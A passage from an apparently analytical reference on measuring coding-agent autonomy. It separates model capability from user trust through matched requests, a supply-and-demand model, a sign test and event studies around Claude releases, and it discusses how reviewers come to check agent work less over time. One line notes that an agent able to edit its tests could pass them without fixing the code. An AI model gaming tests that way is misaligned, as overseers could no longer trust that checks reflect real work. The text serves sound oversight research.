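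The percentiles of separate groups can't be averaged, so the analyst instead weights each June turn by its group's share of turns in January divided by its share in June, and then finds the percentile of the weighted turns. A June turn by an established user on a large project would count twice (30% ÷ 15%), and one by a new user making a small fix would count 0.4 times (20% ÷ 50%).

In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers rated how much autonomy they give agents in 11 kinds of activity, on a scale from close supervision to independent work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities explained only 2.1%. For example, 53% of developers gave agents high autonomy for testing and 34% for planning, but the ratings for both activities ran from one end of the scale to the other. If real usage is similar, adjusting for the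 type of activity alone will remove little of this variation, and following the same accounts over time will remove more. The remaining 70% or so includes measurement error and developers who trust agents with some activities more than others.

Holding the task mix fixed also excludes any effect a new model has on which tasks people delegate. If the model leads people to delegate large projects for the first time, the fixed-mix figure leaves that out and shows only how much more the agent does on the same work. An analyst who wants the model's full effect has to estimate separately how much the model changed the mix.

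### The same request in two products

A stricter comparison uses the same person and the same request. Yang and colleagues did this with two Perplexity products, Search, which answers questions, and Computer, which can also run code, create files and use other apps. They took 100,000 people who used both between late February and late May 2026 and looked for pairs of sessions, one in each product, that the same person had opened with almost the same words. The wording could differ by little more than punctuation and spacing. They analysed 10,000 of these pairs.

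With the person and the request held constant, Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds, a 48-fold gap. The medians were 9 minutes for Computer and 14 seconds for Search. People sent nearly twice as many messages in the Computer sessions, so measuring per message instead of per session reduces the gap to 25-fold.

The researchers kept only Computer sessions in which the agent used at least one tool for taking action. This excluded sessions where Computer behaved like Search, so the gap across all identical requests is probably smaller than the one they measured. Some people may also have turned to Computer because they were disappointed with Search, which would give the sample more tasks that suit an agent.

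Users stopped 3.7% of Computer sessions and 3.4% of Search sessions. Yang and colleagues infer that people largely trust Computer to finish its work. That may be right, but people who start a 26-minute job often go and do something else, so they may not be watching. Computer also paused to consult the user in 38% of sessions, compared with 0.8% for Search, and each pause let the user change course without stopping the session.

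The study compares two products over the same three months, so it can't explain growth over time. But an analyst could use the same method to find requests that a person repeats, such as a weekly sales report, and compare how different models handle them. This matching is important because 73% of Wu and colleagues' respondents choose a model by how difficult the task is. Without matching, the stronger model may have longer turns just because it gets harder work.

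### Account age, calendar date and sign-up date

Matching can't isolate how users' experience affects auto-approval. Auto-approval might depend on how long someone has had an account. It might also depend on the calendar date, because models and products improve, and on the sign-up date, because early adopters differ from later ones. But account age always equals the calendar date minus the sign-up date, so none of the three can change while the other two stay fixed.

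Suppose an analyst compares the January usage of people who joined in October with that of people who joined in December. The October group has older accounts, but its members are also earlier adopters. If the analyst instead follows the October group from November to January, the people stay the same, but they gain experience while the models improve.

Two explanations can fit the same data perfectly. In the first, each month of experience raises a user's auto-approval rate by two percentage points, and nothing else matters. In the second, better models raise everyone's rate by two points a month, each month's new users are two points less permissive than the previous month's, and experience has no effect. Under both, someone who joined in October is up six points by January, and someone who joined in December is up two. No amount of data on account age, calendar date and sign-up date can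 distinguish the two explanations.

An analyst can narrow the possible explanations by assuming, for example, that people who joined in neighbouring months are alike. Sudden changes are also easier to interpret than steady trends. If auto-approval jumps on the same day for accounts of every age, something that happened that day is the likely cause.

Anthropic measured experience by counting sessions, which partly avoids the problem. Two people who joined on the same day may have completed 50 and 500 sessions, so an analyst can compare them in the same week, using the same model. But people choose how often to use an agent, and the most frequent users may have been more permissive from the start. Session counts also exclude experience with other products. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 91% of developers used at least two agents, so a new Claude Code account may belong to someone who has used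 Codex for a year.

### Users who leave

Experience curves also change shape because some users leave, or use the product too rarely to reach the later part of the curve. For example, if three-quarters of newcomers auto-approve 10% of their sessions and the rest auto-approve 50%, the newcomers' average is 20%, as in Anthropic's data. If nobody's rate changes but the permissive group is twice as likely to reach 750 sessions, the average at that point is 26%. For the average there to be 40%, about the level Anthropic found, the permissive group would have to be nine times as likely to reach it. Selection could easily explain part of the rise Anthropic found, but it would have to be extreme to explain all of it.

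Some evidence suggests that novices are more likely to give up. Anthropic's expertise study looked at sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests. Users whom Claude rated as novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. If struggling novices also stop using the product, the remaining users will look more skilled even if none of them has learned anything.

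*SWE-chat* may be missing many failures, because a session doesn't enter the public record if the developer throws away all of the agent's work. The recorded sessions have an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. If 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and each deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 58.6.

A company with full logs can measure this selection directly by comparing the first 50 sessions of people who eventually reached 750 with the first 50 of people who never did. If the people who reached 750 were already auto-approving more, experience didn't cause that difference. Any later rise within that group can't come from users leaving, though better models or new product features could still have caused it.

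### Skill as a rival to trust

Growing skill and growing trust can both make turns longer. A user who has only become more tolerant will let the agent do more, with the same success rate or a worse one, while a user who has learned to give better instructions should get both more work and better results from each prompt.

Anthropic's expertise study provides a partial test, because sessions with more expert users succeeded more often and also had more actions per prompt. Claude judged the outcomes from the transcripts and counted a success as verified only if there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novice sessions had verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. The comparison is between sessions from the same month with the same kind of work, a similar estimated value, the same subject and the same broad type of occupation.

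Skill probably explains much of the difference in actions per prompt between novices and intermediate users. It explains less of the difference between intermediate users and experts, because success improves only modestly between those groups while actions per prompt keep rising. Experts may be attempting harder work, or they may be more willing to let the agent run.

The main weakness of this test is that Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was who tended to correct whom, so a capable user may look like a novice when a session goes badly. This would exaggerate the link between expertise and success.

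Wu and colleagues' survey offers more support for permissiveness. Developers who granted agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. If they had granted it because they had become better at supervising agents, they might be expected to check risky actions more closely or use more safeguards. But the survey answers wouldn't show whether developers had become better at writing instructions. Trust also isn't the only limit on autonomy. When the researchers asked what would persuade developers to grant more, over half of the responses were requests for agents with firm limits, visible actions or changes that are easy to undo. A company could provide all of these without a better model.

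Comparing each person with themselves may be the best way to separate skill from general permissiveness. Expertise depends on the task, so a senior engineer can be an expert in Python and a beginner in Rust. If she uses the same agent for both in the same week, the model, the product and her general attitude to risk stay the same while her skill differs. She may still be more cautious in Rust because she is less able to spot mistakes, so the analyst would need to compare sessions in the same permission mode. The expertise study averages fewer than two sessions per person, which is too few for this comparison. Anthropic's full logs cover many more sessions per account, so the company could run it on users who regularly work in both familiar and unfamiliar languages.

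## A supply and demand model of agent autonomy

An agent's autonomy can rise because the model improves or because its users become more permissive, even when the same people do the same work. Economists faced a similar problem in the early twentieth century, when they tried to use sales records to learn how buyers respond to prices.

A demand curve shows how much buyers would take at each price, and a supply curve shows how much sellers would offer. Sales records give only one price and one quantity for each period, the point where the two curves crossed. If only a crop's harvest varies from year to year, these points trace out the demand curve, because supply shifts while demand stays the same. If both curves shift, the points don't trace out either one.

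*Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (Abbring, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val, 2025) describes an early mistake of this kind. The economist Henry Moore found that the price of pig iron rose when output rose, and in 1914 he presented this as a law of demand. Philip Wright reviewed Moore's book the following year. He noted that rainfall shifts the supply of crops, but it shifts the demand for pig iron because it affects business conditions. Moore's line for pig iron was therefore probably closer to a supply curve. Wright added that Moore's prediction would fail if ironmakers quadrupled their output in the hope of higher prices.

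Working (1927) made the point more general in *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?*. Whether a line fitted to prices and quantities looks like a demand curve or a supply curve depends on which curve shifts more. In 1928 Wright wrote demand and supply as separate equations and showed that a variable that shifts only one of them, such as the weather, can be used to estimate the slope of the other.

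### Burden as the price of autonomy

The model below applies the same idea to agents, but it was constructed for this reference and is not an established result. Exercised autonomy takes the place of quantity. Burden takes the place of price, because users who delegate work have to deal with failures, make corrections and supervise the agent. This burden can be heavy. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites a study in which checking the AI's output took 22.4% of session time. Many of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed found supervising agents mentally demanding, even though most said that agents had reduced their workload.

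Let A be the logarithm of exercised autonomy (for example, of actions per human input), p burden per unit of delegated work, c capability and t permissiveness. The logarithm makes every doubling of autonomy count equally. All four are differences from a starting month, so they begin at zero. The model has two equations:

Supply: p = aA − c

Demand: A = t − bp

where a and b are positive numbers.

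The supply equation gives the burden at each level of autonomy. The slope a is how much burden rises when the same agent does more on its own. Burden rises because longer jobs are harder and an uncaught early mistake can spoil later work. A more capable agent imposes less burden at every level of autonomy, so an increase in c lowers the whole curve.

The demand equation gives the autonomy that users allow at each level of burden. The slope b measures how much less they allow as burden rises. A higher t means that users are more permissive, which shifts the whole curve towards more autonomy.

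Substituting the supply equation into the demand equation gives A = t − b(aA − c). Solving this for A, and then using the supply equation again to find p, gives

A = (t + bc) ÷ (1 + ab)

p = (at − c) ÷ (1 + ab)

An extra unit of permissiveness raises autonomy by 1 ÷ (1 + ab), which is less than a full unit because burden rises as the agent does more on its own, and users respond by taking back some of the freedom they gave it. Burden still ends up higher by a ÷ (1 + ab).

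An extra unit of capability raises autonomy by b ÷ (1 + ab). If users ignored burden, b would be zero and a better model would not raise autonomy. The same extra unit lowers burden by 1 ÷ (1 + ab), which is less than a full unit because users respond by delegating more.

For example, suppose a is 0.5 and b is 1, and an agent starts at 10 actions per prompt with one correction per ten actions. If c rises by 0.6, autonomy rises to about 15 actions per prompt and corrections fall to 0.6 per ten actions. If t rises by 0.6 instead, autonomy also rises to about 15 actions per prompt, but corrections rise to 1.2 per ten actions. An analyst who looks only at autonomy can't tell the two cases apart.

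A differently built model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) leads to the same conclusion. It weighs the cost of reviewing an agent's actions against the harm from unreviewed ones, which grows with autonomy because mistakes build on one another. In one example, the basic harm from an unreviewed action is 0.8 times the cost of reviewing it, and the best choice is to leave 8% of actions unreviewed. That share rises to 50% if a better agent halves the basic harm, or if the user's time becomes twice as valuable, which doubles the cost of review. The average harm from an unreviewed action falls by 22% in the first case but rises by 56% in the second.

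### A test based on signs

Since the two causes move burden in opposite directions, an analyst can learn something from the signs of the changes alone. Rearranging the original equations gives

c = aA − p

t = A + bp

If autonomy has risen and burden has fallen, A is positive and p is negative, so c must be positive. If both have risen, t must be positive. The test works for any positive a and b, so an analyst doesn't have to estimate them first.

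| Autonomy | Burden | What must have happened | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Capability rose | Whether permissiveness rose or fell |
| Up | Up | Permissiveness rose | Whether capability rose or fell |
| Down | Up | Capability fell | Whether permissiveness rose or fell |
| Down | Down | Permissiveness fell | Whether capability rose or fell |

If autonomy rises while burden stays exactly the same, the equations imply that capability growth and user trust both contributed. Real data are rarely that exact, and some users respond so strongly to burden that a better model barely lowers it. For example, a developer who accepts redoing one job in ten delegates longer jobs when the model improves, so her burden looks flat. This suggests that she has become more permissive, although her rule hasn't changed.

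The product can also limit what users choose. *Delegation and Oversight* (2026) presents an economic model of AI products in which users decide how much to delegate, up to a ceiling the product sets. For users already at the ceiling, a better AI model would lower burden without raising autonomy, and greater permissiveness would change neither.

Research on inflation provides a precedent for the sign test. Shapiro (2022), in *How Much Do Supply and Demand Drive Inflation?*, divided US consumer spending into more than 100 categories and predicted each one's price and quantity from past data. Each month, he labelled a category demand-driven if both were above or both below their predictions, supply-driven if one was above and the other below, and ambiguous if either was too close to its prediction to tell. Inflation in April 2022 was 4.8 percentage points above its pre-pandemic average. Supply-driven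 categories accounted for 2.5 points of the difference and demand-driven ones for 1.4.

Shapiro (2022) explains in the technical version, *Decomposing Supply and Demand Driven Inflation*, that the signs identify one kind of shock but not its size, and leave the direction of the other unknown. Weighting many categories by spending turns these yes-or-no labels into a continuous measure. Shapiro also checked the labels against outside events. Surprise tightening by the Federal Reserve, which should reduce demand, lowered demand-driven inflation and had no clear effect on supply-driven inflation.

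An analyst could do something similar with usage logs by grouping sessions by kind of work and type of customer, labelling each group, and weighting the groups by how much the agent did in each. This would give the share of the rise that occurred in groups where, say, capability must have increased. Capability may not have caused all of that share, because permissiveness may have contributed in the same groups.

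Shapiro removes existing trends from the data because they tend to reflect slow influences such as technological improvement. That step would have to change for usage logs, where technological improvement is one of the two things the analyst wants to measure. Changes since a fixed starting month would therefore be more useful than monthly surprises.

Shapiro also found that a cut in the supply of oil raised both the price and the quantity of other fuels, such as propane and firewood. A supply shock in one category can therefore look like a demand shock in another. Similarly, if an agent gets better at writing tests, its users might become more willing to let it deploy software. The deployment sessions would then appear to show greater permissiveness, even though the change was caused by a better model.

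### The test applied to Anthropic's staff

In Anthropic's internal figures for late 2025, employees intervened less and the agent succeeded more often, which seems to fit the first row of the table. If the agent took as many actions per session as before, it took about 64% more actions per intervention, so autonomy rose. The higher success rate suggests that burden fell. According to the sign test, capability must have risen, but employees may also have become more permissive.

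The argument depends on the success rate, because a drop in interventions counts as both more autonomy and less supervision. Employees who simply stopped intervening would produce both signs, though probably not a higher success rate. The main weakness is that the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the interventions come from all kinds of sessions.

The sign test also can't separate a better model from a more skilled user, because c in the equations is anything that lowers burden at a given level of autonomy. A user who learns to steer the agent out of trouble reduces failures and can safely delegate more, which produces the same signs as a better model. Among sessions that ran into trouble in Anthropic's expertise study, 15% of expert sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novice sessions.

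A better harness also lets an agent work for longer between prompts. If an update makes Claude Code run the tests before it reports that a job is done, for example, it will catch more of its own mistakes. Anthropic says that the product's efficiency improves daily, so five months of internal use would include many such changes. To attribute the result to the model, an analyst would need to compare models used by the same people with the same version of the harness.

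The expertise study provides weak evidence that at least some of the improvement came from causes all users shared. In sessions that produced code, success rates rose both for people in software occupations and for everyone else, and the gap between the two groups stayed at about five percentage points for seven months. A better model or harness would produce this pattern, though both groups might also have learned at the same pace.

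Harder tasks have the opposite effect and look like a decline in capability. If people give a better model harder work, burden can rise even though the model makes fewer mistakes on any given job. The sign test therefore needs the same mix of tasks in both periods.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

Most measures of burden in usage logs depend on the user noticing a problem. Someone who stops watching the agent also stops interrupting and correcting it. Suppose an agent makes 10 mistakes in a given amount of work, and a developer catches 8 of them. She then becomes more permissive, delegates longer jobs and checks less. The agent now makes 14 mistakes in the same amount of work, but she catches only 6. Mistakes have risen by 40%, while recorded mistakes have fallen by 25%. An analyst using the sign test would conclude that the model had improved, although it hasn't changed.

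Counting approval prompts as part of the burden causes the same problem. A user who switches to automatic approval removes all of them at once, which makes the agent look less burdensome.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied how reviews of agent-written code changed with experience among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from agents on GitHub. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. On the sign test, this looks like an improvement in the agents, since reviewers accepted more of their work and corrected less.

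Yu and colleagues think it more likely that reviewers got into the habit of approving. They point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, so this pattern fits both explanations. Approval rates followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the calendar date. This is better evidence against the explanation that agents improved, although any one reviewer's count also rises over time. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that settling the matter would take a direct measure of the quality of the agents' code.

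*SWE-chat* has such a measure for one kind of fault. When the agent wrote virtually all of the code in a commit (a saved set of changes), users kept 65.0% of the lines it produced, compared with 55.9% when they wrote the code together, which suggests a lower burden. But an automated security scanner found that the agent-written commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 for the joint ones. People can therefore keep more of an agent's code without the code being safer. The two kinds of session may involve different projects, so the difference in vulnerabilities doesn't show what less scrutiny does to code.

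### Better measures of burden

Reverted changes, failed tests and audited samples depend less on whether the user was watching. A revert undoes a change that has already entered the project, sometimes because another person has run into a problem with it. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For OpenHands, another coding agent, the rate was 34% higher than for humans. Because reverts are rare, an analyst would need roughly 40,000 commits from each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.1% to 0.9%. Faulty code may also never be reverted if nobody uses it.

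Another option is to measure how long code lasts before someone changes it, but the results can depend on how the analyst does this. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed 854,139 lines from 215 open-source projects in 88 ways. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses of code from Devin, a fully autonomous agent, found that people changed it sooner than human code. Only 3 did once the researchers allowed for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. It is therefore best to choose the definitions before seeing the results and to allow for differences between projects.

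Automated tests give the same result whether or not anyone is watching. The share of finished jobs that fail the tests is more useful than the total number of test failures, because a careful agent may run the tests many times while it works. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the tests, or it could pass them without fixing the code.

The most direct measure is a monthly audit, in which reviewers check a random sample of finished jobs with the same care each time and without knowing which model or user produced them. The audit also shows how many mistakes users miss. If it finds that a developer catches 43% of the agent's mistakes, an analyst can divide the number of mistakes the developer corrects by 0.43 to estimate the total. A more elaborate method, detection controlled estimation, uses results from several inspectors or inspection technologies to draw conclusions about a whole population,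 even one that nobody observes directly (Bradford, Kleit and colleagues, 2001, *Testing efficacy with detection controlled estimation*).

### Movements, shifts and earned trust

Economists distinguish a movement along a demand curve from a shift of the curve. Someone who buys more apples because the price has fallen is moving along her demand curve. If she buys more at the same price because she has come to like apples more, the curve has shifted. Similarly, users who delegate more because a better model has lowered the burden are moving along the curve, and t stays the same. If they allow more autonomy at the same burden, the curve has shifted and t has risen.

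Trust blurs this distinction because people base it on results. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes how people's trust in automation rises after successes, falls much more sharply after failures, and settles with repeated use of the same system. In one experiment with an automated pump, trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable but dropped steeply after trials 26 and 40 of 60.

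The model can include earned trust by letting permissiveness respond to burden over time. Suppose that t gradually rises when burden falls, until t = −kp, where k measures how strongly good results build trust. The demand equation then becomes

A = −(b + k)p

In the long run, users respond to burden with a slope of b + k instead of b. An apparent shift of the short-run curve is also a movement along a long-run curve.

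In the earlier example, an agent started at 10 actions per prompt and one correction per ten actions, with a at 0.5 and b at 1. Let k also be 1. When c rises by 0.6, autonomy soon reaches about 15 actions per prompt and corrections fall to 0.6 per ten actions. As users come to trust the new model, autonomy rises to about 18 and corrections rise to 0.7. Autonomy and burden rise together in this second stage, so the sign test correctly indicates that users became more permissive, although they did so only because the model had improved.

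If the analyst compares the month before the release with the end of the second stage, autonomy is up and burden is down, so the test points to capability. Both results are valid, and which one to use depends on the question. Earned trust counts as part of the model's effect when forecasting how the next model will affect autonomy, but as permissiveness when asking whether users' attitudes have changed since the release.

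Some organisations may adopt an explicit rule for giving an agent more autonomy as it earns trust. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) describes a policy that limits how much of each type of task an agent may handle, based on the evidence for its reliability. If a company records when and why it raised these limits, an analyst can see which increases followed good results.

Without such a record, the shape of the rise in autonomy gives some evidence of its cause. Trust in the same system eventually levels off, so a rise that comes from earned trust should slow if the model stays the same. If autonomy keeps rising steadily for many months with no new model, something else is probably contributing, such as a change in the harness or in users' skill.

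Trust can also grow when results haven't improved. A user who checks less sees fewer mistakes, which may make her more trusting and lead her to check even less. She would then correct the agent less often, as she would if it were making fewer mistakes, so the analyst would need an audit to tell whether it had earned her trust.

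## Model releases as natural experiments

A model release changes what an agent can do, on a date its users didn't choose. If the same people delegate more work shortly afterwards, before their attitudes have had much time to change, the new model is a likely cause. Economists call this comparison an event study, in which they line up the data around an event and look for a break in the trend. But companies often change other things on the same day, and users can take weeks to adjust to a new model.

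### Setting up an event study

Suppose a company releases a new model on 1 June, and an analyst wants to know how it affected actions per prompt. The analyst must first choose a window, such as the four weeks before and after the release. A short window leaves users less time to become more skilled or more trusting, but it can miss much of the model's effect if people respond slowly, so it is worth reporting the result after one, four and twelve weeks.

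The analyst should include only accounts that were active both before and after the release, since a release attracts new users. The tasks should also be as similar as possible, so the analyst can match repeated requests or reweight tasks to a fixed mix. Work that people delegate for the first time should be counted separately.

The analyst should also compare the old and new models within one harness version, since some users put off updates and a product change could otherwise be mistaken for a better model. If the new model works only with a new harness version, the analyst can estimate only their joint effect.

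Users who stay on the old model show what might have happened without the release. Suppose people who switch go from 12 actions per prompt to 15 (up 25%), while people who stay go from 10 to 10.5 (up 5%). Dividing 1.25 by 1.05 gives an estimated effect of 19%. But people who switch immediately may be more enthusiastic, and their use may already have been growing faster. The analyst can check this by comparing the two groups' trends before June. If some subscription plans get the model earlier than others, it is better to compare everyone who has access with everyone who doesn't, whether or not they switch. This makes the measured effect smaller, but individual enthusiasm no longer affects who is in each group.

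The analyst then repeats the calculation for placebo dates, on which the company released nothing. If ten such dates give results between −4% and +5%, an estimate of 19% for a real release stands out. If several of them give 15%, the method is mostly measuring ordinary growth.

Even a clear jump at a model release may not come from capability alone. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes data from Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents. The share of developers who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a single month, coinciding with the releases of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The new models may have been reliable enough to justify this, or developers may have heard that they were. Auditing the agents' mistakes before and after the releases would help distinguish the two explanations.

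### What smooth growth can rule out

Anthropic's autonomy study found that the longest Claude Code turns grew steadily across several model releases. Anthropic argued that growth driven purely by capability would have come in sharp jumps. If users respond to a new model immediately, this is a good argument that capability wasn't the only cause. It is a much weaker argument that capability played a small part, because gradual adoption can make a sudden gain in capability appear as steady growth.

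Suppose a new model warrants turns 30% longer, meaning that users would eventually let it run that much longer without becoming any more permissive. If they close a fifth of the remaining gap each week, turns lengthen by 6 percentage points in the first week, 4.8 in the second and 3.8 in the third. After n weeks, the total rise is

30 × (1 − 0.8^n)

which comes to 28 points after 12 weeks. Anthropic's longest turns grew by about 4% a week on average, so a first week of 6% would hardly be noticeable.

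Slow take-up of new capability could even account for the whole rise that Anthropic reported. Suppose two releases come eight weeks apart, each justifying turns 40% longer than before, and users again close a fifth of the gap between actual and justified length each week. If the longest turns start at 25 minutes, they reach 33 minutes by the second release and 45 minutes six weeks later, and no week adds much more than three minutes. The 40% is a guess that happens to fit the start and end of Anthropic's series, so the example shows only that capability growth could have caused the rise.

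The example would still be visible on the chart. Growth slows to less than half a minute a week just before the second release, then rises to about three minutes a week just after it, so the line bends without jumping. Anthropic described the actual growth as steady, which is some evidence against this scenario. If users adjusted more slowly, or started adjusting at different times, the bends would be gentler and harder to see. Weekly growth rates with the release dates marked would therefore be more informative than the level of the series.

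Anthropic plotted a seven-day average. If a release raised the measure by 30% overnight, the average would spread that rise over a week, at about four points a day. That is still far steeper than the usual growth, so the jump would remain visible.

Faster output could hide much of an increase in work per turn. If a new model does 30% more work per turn but works 20% faster, its turns are only about 8% longer (1.3 ÷ 1.2). A model that thinks for longer can produce a jump in turn length even when the work is unchanged.

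The 99.9th percentile depends on a small number of turns, probably from a small number of people. According to Cursor, the most engaged tenth of its users accounted for nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. If heavy users are also the first to try a new model, the longest turns should change sooner after a release than the average turn. Smooth growth in the 99.9th percentile would then be better evidence against a pure capability explanation than smooth growth in the median. But a few people's holidays and deadlines can also move this percentile, and a real jump may be hard to distinguish from that noise.

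### How quickly people take up a new model

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied three months of daily usage in early 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps and developers buy access to many companies' models. During that period, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usage of each new model jumped at first and stabilised within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the two Gemini models had no obvious effect on the use of their rivals.

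*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study, reached similar conclusions. The ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of usage, up from about 30% in September, and none of them had been released as of February. How quickly users switched depended on the type of work. In programming, the lead passed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, 4 and 4.5 immediately after each release, while people working on trivia and marketing had not yet moved to the latest version of their favourite model.

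If programmers switch models this fast, slow switching is unlikely to have smoothed Anthropic's series. But a developer can select a new model on its first day and keep giving it the same small jobs. The effect on autonomy depends on how soon people change what they delegate, which OpenRouter's token counts don't measure.

Cursor and Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, provide more direct evidence from a study of developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) reports that developers first used better models for more work of similar complexity, then moved on to more complex tasks four to six weeks later. Over the whole period, low-complexity messages rose by 22% and high-complexity messages by 68%. The study suggests that developers need time to discover what a new model can do, and that companies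 need time to reorganise their work around it.

With a lag this long, a four-week event study would find an increase in the number of requests but miss the later increase in their size. The jumps that Anthropic looked for would also appear a month or more after each release, and they would be less distinct if some companies adapted sooner than others.

The link to particular releases is weak, though. Melas-Kyriazi names Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both released at the end of 2025, as the big advances of the period. Most of the growth in complex messages came in the study's last six weeks, a stretch that began roughly two to three months after Opus 4.5 came out. By then Opus 4.6 was about to be released or already out. The late rise could be a slow response to the earlier models, a quick response to Opus 4.6, or the result of a change in how companies used Cursor.

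Developers describe a more sudden change than the logs show. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes Opus 4.5 in Claude Code as a key moment for AI-assisted programming. It quotes the developer Simon Willison, who thought that small improvements had crossed an invisible line and made many harder problems solvable. This is consistent with capability improving quickly while users' habits changed slowly, but the essay dates from May 2026, and people may remember a gradual change as a sudden one.

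### The releases from September 2025 to February 2026

Anthropic changed its usage limits several times during the period its series covers. These limits matter because a subscriber who reaches one has to stop, regardless of what the model could have done next.

Some of the dates come from Anthropic's notices. The forum thread *Claude Code weekly rate limits* quotes one about weekly limits, and mweichert's *Are Opus and Sonnet limits independent or shared after Nov 24 update?* quotes another about changes that came with Opus 4.5. PiunikaWeb (2025) and the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported on subscribers' complaints, and AI Scroll's *$200 and Still Discriminated* covers later restrictions on other companies' tools. *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) lists what arrived with that model.

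| Date | Model release | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | None | Anthropic introduces weekly limits on top of its five-hour ones |
| Late September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some subscribers report using up a week's allowance within hours |
| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic raises limits and removes the separate cap on Opus |
| 25–31 December | None | Anthropic doubles limits as a holiday gift |
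| Early January 2026 | None | Limits return to normal; the longest turns exceed 45 minutes |
| 9 January | None | Anthropic stops other companies' coding tools from using Claude subscriptions |
| From mid-January | None | The longest turns become somewhat shorter |
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic introduces teams of agents that work in parallel |

Many developers considered Opus 4.5 a large advance, so its release would be the best event to study if the limits on subscribers' Opus use hadn't loosened at the same time. Subscribers who had been hitting the Opus cap could now keep working, and would have done so even if the new model had been no better than the old one. Customers who pay per token could provide a comparison, since the cap didn't apply to them. If their turns lengthened as much as the subscribers' did, the change in limits probably mattered little.

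The doubled limits at the end of December may have contributed to the peak in early January. Anthropic attributed the later decline to the growing number of users and the end of the holidays, but tighter limits are another possible explanation. dev.ua reports that one customer estimated a fall of about 60% in the tokens available, while Anthropic said that it had only ended the temporary increase. The extra allowance ended on 31 December, about two weeks before the longest turns began to shorten, so the timing does not match this explanation well. Limits also apply to total use over hours or days, so they end a 45-minute turn early only if the user is already close to the maximum.

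The restriction on other companies' tools could have raised or lowered the series. People who had been running Claude for hours through another product had to move to Claude Code, pay by the token or stop using Claude. Heavy users who moved would have made long turns more common.

Opus 4.6 is the only release that observers have linked to a visible change in the series. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* describes the longest turns as rebounding when the model came out. The Decoder mentions only the rise and the slight decline in the same chart. Anthropic's study appeared 13 days after the release, and the chart uses a seven-day average, so only about the last week of points could cover only days after the release. A few unusual days could account for a rebound that short.

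The model might also have lengthened turns without doing more work. Opus 4.6 came with adaptive thinking, which adjusts the amount of reasoning to how difficult a task appears, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. Latent Space also reports that the standard tests run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, took about 58 million output tokens with Opus 4.6 and 74 million with Sonnet 4.6, compared with 25 million with Sonnet 4.5. At the same output speed, Sonnet 4.6 would have taken about three times as long as Sonnet 4.5 to answer the same questions.

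### Other changes that come with a release

Fradkin points out that a study of a single release assumes that no other event of similar size happened at the same time, and that the release itself didn't draw people to the platform or away from it. Both assumptions are often doubtful for coding agents, and usage limits are one example of this problem.

Publicity about a release can make people more willing to delegate before they have tried the new model, and rival releases add to that publicity. LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026) describes the two models, released within weeks of each other, as together resetting expectations of what coding agents can do. A Claude Code user who became more ambitious in January may have been responding to either release. Users who stay on an old model read the same news, so comparing them with users who switch removes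 part of the effect of publicity.

Price is easier to check. Demirer and colleagues found that companies with closed models rarely change a model's price after launch, and often charge about as much for a new version as for the one it replaces. For subscribers, though, the effective price depends on how quickly their allowance runs out, so a model that uses more tokens for the same job is more expensive even if the subscription fee stays the same.

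Harness updates are probably the most serious threat because they are so frequent. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 518 releases of the Codex harness in 293 days. At that rate, an event study with four weeks on each side of a model release would span about 100 harness releases. Many coding agents update automatically or press users to upgrade, so most people never choose the version they run.

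Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured the effect of such updates by changing only the harness. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent built for Alibaba's Qwen models, with the same open-weight model on the same 50 software problems. They ran each release twice on each problem, for 3,500 runs in total.

The share of problems solved averaged 30.5% across the releases and showed no statistically significant trend. The best result, 39%, came from one of the earliest versions. Token use per problem rose by more than 70%, from about 391,000 in the first nine versions to 668,000 in the latest. The later versions started with slightly longer instructions and called the model more often, and each call sent the whole conversation again.

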